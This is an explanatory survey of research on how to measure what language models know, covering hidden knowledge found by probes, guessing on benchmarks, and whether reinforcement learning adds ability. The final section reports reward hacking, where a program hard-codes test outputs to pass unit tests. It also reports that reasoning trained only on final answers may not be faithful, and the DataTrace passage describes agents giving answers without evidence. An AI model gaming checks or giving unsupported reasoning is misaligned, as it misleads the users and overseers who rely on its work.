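A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used one to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that are easier to recover from a model's internal activity than from the probabilities it assigns. The study tested post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

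For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another model mark them against the true answer. If the true answer hadn't come up, they added it to the list. They then scored every answer. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scored higher.

They computed it with four kinds of score:

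- the answer's sequence probability after the question;
- the same probability adjusted for length;
- the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct;
- the output of a probe that reads the model's internal activity after the question and answer.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The list contained two correct and four incorrect answers, so there were eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Sequence probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" question did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

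Across the three models, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Among the output-based methods, asking the model whether an answer was true always worked best, so these models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Testers can use this difference without looking inside the network.

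Most surprisingly, on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct. All the samples were wrong on 56% of questions, so the probe succeeded on about a sixth of these. A random ranking would do as well if there were typically only five different wrong answers per question, and far worse if there were dozens, so the result is hard to judge without knowing how many there were. It would also help to add wrong answers that the model had never written, to check that the probe doesn't rank unwritten answers higher whether or not they are true.

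The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so even a sound result shows only that the network's activity contains information separating right answers from wrong ones. The network may not use that information when it writes. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the true answer.

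A failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The information may be in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or the probe's training questions may have been too few or too different from the test questions.

### Boosting the signal for a task

Yang and colleagues changed a model's internal activity as well as reading it. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and identified the words that each head's output made more likely. For some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these words seemed to describe the task. When the task was to give an opposite, the top words included "opposite" and "reverse", and when it was to give a capital, they included "cities".

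On average, 73% of the heads that named a task were the same for few-shot prompts and plain instructions. These heads were more active on prompts that led to right answers. When they were less active, other associations could determine the answer. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the model sometimes named the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of Dodge.

To test whether weak activity caused the failures, the researchers replaced these heads' activity on failed prompts with a strengthened average of their activity on successful prompts. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly. The average came from many questions, so it carried information about the task but little about any single answer. The model must therefore have supplied the answers itself, which a probe can't show.

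The repair worked for only some of the failed prompts, and the 17 main tasks were simple ones, such as naming a capital or an opposite. The definition of these heads was also loose, since a head qualified if at least one of its top ten words matched on at least a tenth of the prompts. Still, the experiment points to a physical mechanism by which a prompt can fail to call up a skill the model has.

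### Right answers without the skill

The methods so far guard against underrating a model. A test can also overrate one, because a right answer may come from a guess.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) grade an AI agent's answer separately from its evidence. They plant a fault in a working database, and the agent has to find the cause. In one case, a revenue figure is \$124 million when it should be \$127 million, because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspects the exchange rates and payments and traces how they feed into the total. Another looks only at the final figure and a log, but still names the exchange-rate table as the cause. Both get full marks for the answer, but only the first has evidence for it.

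Seven proprietary models named the right cause 48% of the time on average. An average of 18% of each model's right answers were unsupported, meaning that the agent had inspected less than half of the relevant objects. This measure is based on only one route from symptom to cause, so a right answer reached by another valid route may look like a guess. An answer can also count as supported when the agent opened every relevant table but used none of them.

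Yes-or-no questions are especially easy to pass by guessing. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 300 short proofs in symbolic logic, half of them correct. A model had to judge each proof and, if it found a fault, identify the first error. The table compares the share of correct verdicts with the share that were still correct when the model also had to identify the first error in a faulty proof.

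| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 23% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |

GPT-4o scored 51%, about the same as random guessing. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so it correctly rejected most of the faulty ones without having found the faults. The stronger models' scores fell much less.

A model can still gain points on the stricter score by guessing, because it only has to give a verdict when a proof is correct. A model that accepted every proof would score 50%, more than twice GPT-4o's score. Reporting results on the faulty proofs separately would fix this. The stricter score can also be too harsh, since a model that finds the right error loses the point if it calls it a syntax error instead of a logical one.

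A model can also write a wrong proof despite having the relevant skill. On a harder set of problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid. GPT-5.2, for example, had concluded "A15" from "A16 or A15". Each model recognised all of its errors, which numbered between 58 and 161 per model. Because every step was invalid, a model that always objected would also have scored 100%, but these models gave suitable counterexamples as well. The models knew the rules they had broken but failed to apply them in the middle of a long proof.

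A trained model can also score low because it doesn't attempt a problem it might be able to solve. This may have happened when o3 returned an empty proof and wrote that the problem was too complex.

### A protocol for one task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a base model has learned the capitals of countries and provinces. The developer collects 200 places, uses 100 for training and choosing prompts, and keeps the other 100 for the final scores. If the developer used the final questions to choose the best of twenty prompts, that prompt's score would be partly luck. The developer also decides in advance which spellings to accept, and includes the largest city in each place that isn't its capital among the wrong options.

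The results below are invented. For the shuffled key, the program marks each answer against another place's capital, which roughly estimates how often an answer would be marked correct by chance.

| Test on the 100 reserved places | Right | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, four options | 27 | 25 from guessing |
| Full answer text, same options | 64 | 33 with the question removed |
| Open question, greedy decoding | 48 | 1 with a shuffled key |
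| Right under all six wordings | 35 | 0 with a shuffled key |
| Right under at least one of six wordings | 59 | 3 with a shuffled key |
| At least one right answer in 100 samples | 81 | 14 with a shuffled key |
| Greedy decoding after fine-tuning on the other 100 | 63 | 1 after the same training from random parameters |

The full-answer score shows that the model knows at least some of the capitals, although the letter score alone would suggest that it knows none. The score after fine-tuning is the best single estimate of what it knows, because none of the reserved capitals appeared in the training examples and an open answer is seldom right by luck.

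The 81 needs more checking because a model that knows only which cities are in a country will name the capital if sampled enough times, and the shuffled key doesn't allow for this. Suppose the model solved 18 places only through repeated sampling. For each one, the developer asks the model whether the correct city is the capital and, separately, whether the largest other city is. The model passes if it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing would pass for four or five of the 18, so if the model passes for five, those 18 don't count as knowledge.

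That leaves 19 places with no right answer in 100 samples. A probe trained on the first 100 places ranks the true capital first for four of these 19, compared with about one expected from a random ranking, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

The developer can report that the model reliably names 35 of the 100 capitals and has probably learned roughly 63. The four capitals that only the probe found may be stored in the network, but users would be unlikely to see them. If the task had been a skill such as decoding a cipher, the estimate of 63 would be less certain, because the fine-tuning could have taught the model the rule.

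## What changes when a model is trained on the task's own score?

In the invented test of capitals, the base model answered many more questions correctly at least once in 100 samples than it did with greedy decoding. Few users would search through 100 samples, so developers train the model to give its good answers more often. Pretraining compares the model's prediction for each token with the token an author wrote, while much of post-training scores a whole answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

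### Learning from people's choices

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used such choices to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. The model had already learned from example summaries. They then repeated three steps:

1. They collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, and asked people to pick the better of two.
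2. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the log odds that people would prefer a given summary. If one summary scores 1 point above another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.
3. They trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. This step is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

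In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 using a broad range of written instructions. It did so because a base model, which is trained to predict text, doesn't always do what users want. For example, it may continue a question with more questions, because the web has many lists of them. People preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

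People can easily prefer a small model that follows instructions to a large one that goes off topic, so that preference result doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge. Raters also liked the models that imitated ChatGPT, although those models had not gained general knowledge.

### Rewarding checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with a stored one or running unit tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this wherever a task allows it. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, so a model in training can find and exploit its errors, for example through flattery, which has no effect on whether an answer passes a program's check.

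A widely used method, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each problem, often 16, and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. It then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for the rest. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single right answer among 16 gets 3.87, so a rare success counts for more.

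If all 16 answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dead zone, because it covers the problems that would extend what the model can do. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%.

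Developers often add a penalty, $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the model from drifting too far. For a single prompt, the ideal result is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a right answer gains a factor of about 22,000 over a wrong one. If the starting model was right 1% of the time, the ideal result is right 99.6% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, the result is still right only about twice in 100,000.

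According to this formula, training can only change the probabilities of answers the model could already give. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one problem can therefore make a correct answer to another more likely, so we need experiments to find out whether training adds ability.

### Do base models catch up?

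*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that it doesn't. The paper compares models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it mainly uses Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions of them that other groups had trained on checkable answers.

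The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base model and is limited by it. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can go beyond that limit.

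A base model might succeed by luck when given many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of its right answers. They took 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one right answer came with correct reasoning. The same was true of five of six harder AIME problems, after excluding one unclear case. Luck therefore explains little of the base models' recovery on easy problems, but six problems are too few to be sure about hard ones.

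*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before training but right afterward. The base model could already solve each of them within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average. The study also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a larger gain from better formatting.

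### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues, who had found that power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME problems, also looked for the tokens that account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They let a Qwen3 base model write each answer, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain. The table shows results on 120 AIME problems.

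| Model | One attempt | At least one right in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 66.8% |

The trained 4-billion-parameter model began every solution with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", usually before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places cut its accuracy by more than half. Pausing helped when it came at the right moment. Most of the borrowed tokens weren't pauses, and in a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

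The base model had caught up with the trained one by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the mixture solved more problems than the trained model. It also solved more than the base model, though that lead is less certain because its 95% interval just includes zero. Training had made the model's choices better but less varied. In 16 answers to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2. A trained model's score over many samples may therefore understate what it learned.

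### Problems just out of reach

Researchers who test Qwen or Llama models don't know exactly what those models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing all the training text themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to 200,000 problems of a chosen difficulty. They counted an answer as right only if every step was right too.

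On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the score when the model had one attempt at each problem, but not when it had 128. On longer problems, the score for 128 attempts also rose, by up to 42%, if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, a few of which the base model could already solve. Training on these also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

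The researchers argue that this reconciles the two sides. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests cover material that is common in pretraining text, so training on the score has little left to add. The gains appear on tasks that pretraining barely covered, provided the model sometimes succeeds at them. This explains the pattern well, though the evidence comes from very small models and one kind of problem.

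Another experiment varied the share of pretraining examples that used a new setting, such as sums about a school instead of a zoo. When basic problems in the new setting made up 0.1% of the examples or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to that setting. When they made up 1%, the skill transferred even to the longest problems.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives similar evidence from 80 held-out problems grouped into five difficulty levels. Within 64 samples, the base model solved half of the easiest group, one problem in the next group and none in the other three. Reinforcement learning kept improving performance on the hard groups after gains from a simpler method, fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, had levelled off.

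### Combining skills

Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the clearest claim that models had learned a new skill. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), their models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, but never saw the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and they could apply this skill in new settings. The functions were simple operations on strings of letters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses them as 24 "atomic skills".

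Others had less success with the same idea. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five sub-problems. Models learned to solve these chains if they had earlier seen worked examples with two sub-problems, but did not improve at all if they had only practised sub-problems one at a time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same on chains of four string functions. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Models given a short warm-up on combined examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning after the warm-up brought them to about 50% with half as many training tokens.

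Qu argues that learning depends on both whether a model can do each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. A model that can apply each of four functions perfectly but tries to chain them only once in a million attempts will almost never receive a reward. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that could reliably do every step learned nothing for this reason, but a modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start learning. Yuan and colleagues may have found otherwise because their models already produced a few complete solutions by chance.

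In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found, the gain shows what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do together, but is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

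Finding a completely new method is harder than combining known ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed two together. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was more successful at combining skills in programming, where it could merge two pieces of a simulation, but it solved almost no problems of a new kind. The model had 4 billion parameters, so its failures are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

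### What many samples can't settle

Both sides rely on scores over many attempts, and these can rise or fall without the model gaining or losing an ability. Suppose a model uses a valid method once in 10,000 attempts, and training makes the method ten times as common. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%, although the model could already use it. If training instead cuts a method's probability from 1% to 0.01%, that chance falls from almost 100% to 10%, although the model can still use the method.

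Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found both outcomes in practice. After training on 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B usually solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than before. On a task called BoxNet, where it had rarely succeeded, the share it solved rose from 34% to 51%. On one set of programming problems, the direction of the change depended on whether the training data included code.

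Each model answered 240 questions 16 times. The trained model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 against the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, for example, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster binary search. The base model may still use these methods occasionally, because a method it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

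The evidence fits Qu's view that there is no single answer to whether reinforcement learning adds ability. On familiar mathematics and code, it mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Near the limit of what a model can do, training can produce longer solutions by combining steps the model can already do, as long as some attempts succeed. Whether an answer that appeared once in a million samples was "already there" before training matters less to a user, who could not practically have found it by sampling.

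### A larger model or a better objective?

Before most of this work, people debated how much the training objective mattered compared with model size. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a forum post from July 2021 or earlier, proposed an experiment on a model like GPT-3 that predicts both English and French. Developers would train the model to answer questions about French grammar and word meanings correctly, but reward its answers about tone only for being plausible. They would then check whether the answers about tone were also true.

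One participant in the discussion guessed that the effect might be hard to see, because on tasks where models were still far from perfect, a model trained on the naive objective would beat one trained on the right objective if it were ten times larger. But the same person thought translation was an unusually easy case, and expected the better objective to win when a model had to explain a sentence.

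The InstructGPT results went against the general version of the guess, at least for what people prefer. The AIME results above measure correct answers, but across a smaller difference in size. With one attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning scored 19.8%, the same as the 8-billion-parameter base model, so training on the score had about the same effect as doubling the model's size. With 256 attempts, the larger base model was ahead by 7 points, so the extra size helped it solve a wider range of problems in a way that the training did not. Neither result tests a tenfold difference in size on checkable answers.

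### Changing pretraining itself

Developers could change what a model learns during pretraining instead of correcting it afterwards. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues automatically scored stretches of the training text and marked each as good or bad. The model still learned to predict all of it, but after training they could ask for text that follows the "good" mark. This produced far less unwanted text, such as insults. The method resembles the Codex study's suggestion to label code by quality. It suits a predictor because the model learns from bad text what bad text looks like, without learning to write it by default.

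*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason before it predicts the next token of existing text and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. Any web page can therefore supply answers to check predictions against, but those answers are still what an author wrote, so on the pages about Australia the model would get the most reward by always saying Sydney.

Reinforcement learning on task scores can also start before pretraining has finished. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) tried this on copies of a model saved during pretraining, and that it improved reasoning even in fairly early copies. Scores rose both when the model had one attempt at a problem and when it had many. When they fine-tuned the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of its answers instead.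 The order of the stages may therefore explain part of the dispute over whether base models catch up.

A less drastic change is to keep next-token prediction but train on different text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used part of a fixed training budget for a middle stage that applied the pretraining objective to problems similar to those used in reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, this performed 10.8% better than using the whole budget for reinforcement learning.

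### What the model loses

Training on a score should make a model worse at predicting ordinary text wherever the two objectives conflict. For example, a model trained to answer "Canberra" would predict the 100 pages about Australia less well than before. A model that begins every solution with "Alright" also predicts poorly how people begin theirs. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this decline, but it also limits how far the score can rise.

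Training on a task's score can make a model worse at other tasks, as well as at predicting text. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. Both got better at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Fine-tuning on worked solutions instead did more harm, and made Gemma worse in every area outside mathematics. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why Qwen was harmed less.

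Scoring answers as 1 or 0 also does not reward a model for keeping its probabilities in line with its accuracy. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, the model gets the highest average score by always giving the first. Training therefore pushes its probability for that answer towards 1, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time. This would explain why GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after post-training.

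### When the score is the wrong target

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and leading models do far better. By 2026 the best of them made few mistakes on short logical proofs or on small programs, including programs in obscure languages when they could run their code. All of these leading models have been through post-training, but we can't tell from their scores how much of the improvement comes from it and how much from size and better pretraining data.

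A high score can still be misleading if the scoring rule accepts wrong solutions. For example, a program that hard-codes the expected output for each test input passes its unit tests but fails on other inputs. Pretraining would give such a program low probability, because people rarely write them. Reinforcement learning would make it more common once the model tried it, because it earns the same reward as a real solution.

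The same applies to reasoning when the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) checks whether a second model can work out the answer from the written reasoning without seeing the question. It concludes that rewarding right answers does not ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that the answer depends on it. A reader who trusts an answer because the steps look careful may be relying on text that was not scored during training.

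Zhang, Neubig and Yue rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, which reduced such shortcuts and improved accuracy. They could do this because they had generated every problem from a known sequence of steps. Most real tasks have no such record, so a developer has to pay people to check the steps or train another model to do it. A model that grades reasoning can make the same mistakes as one that grades summaries.
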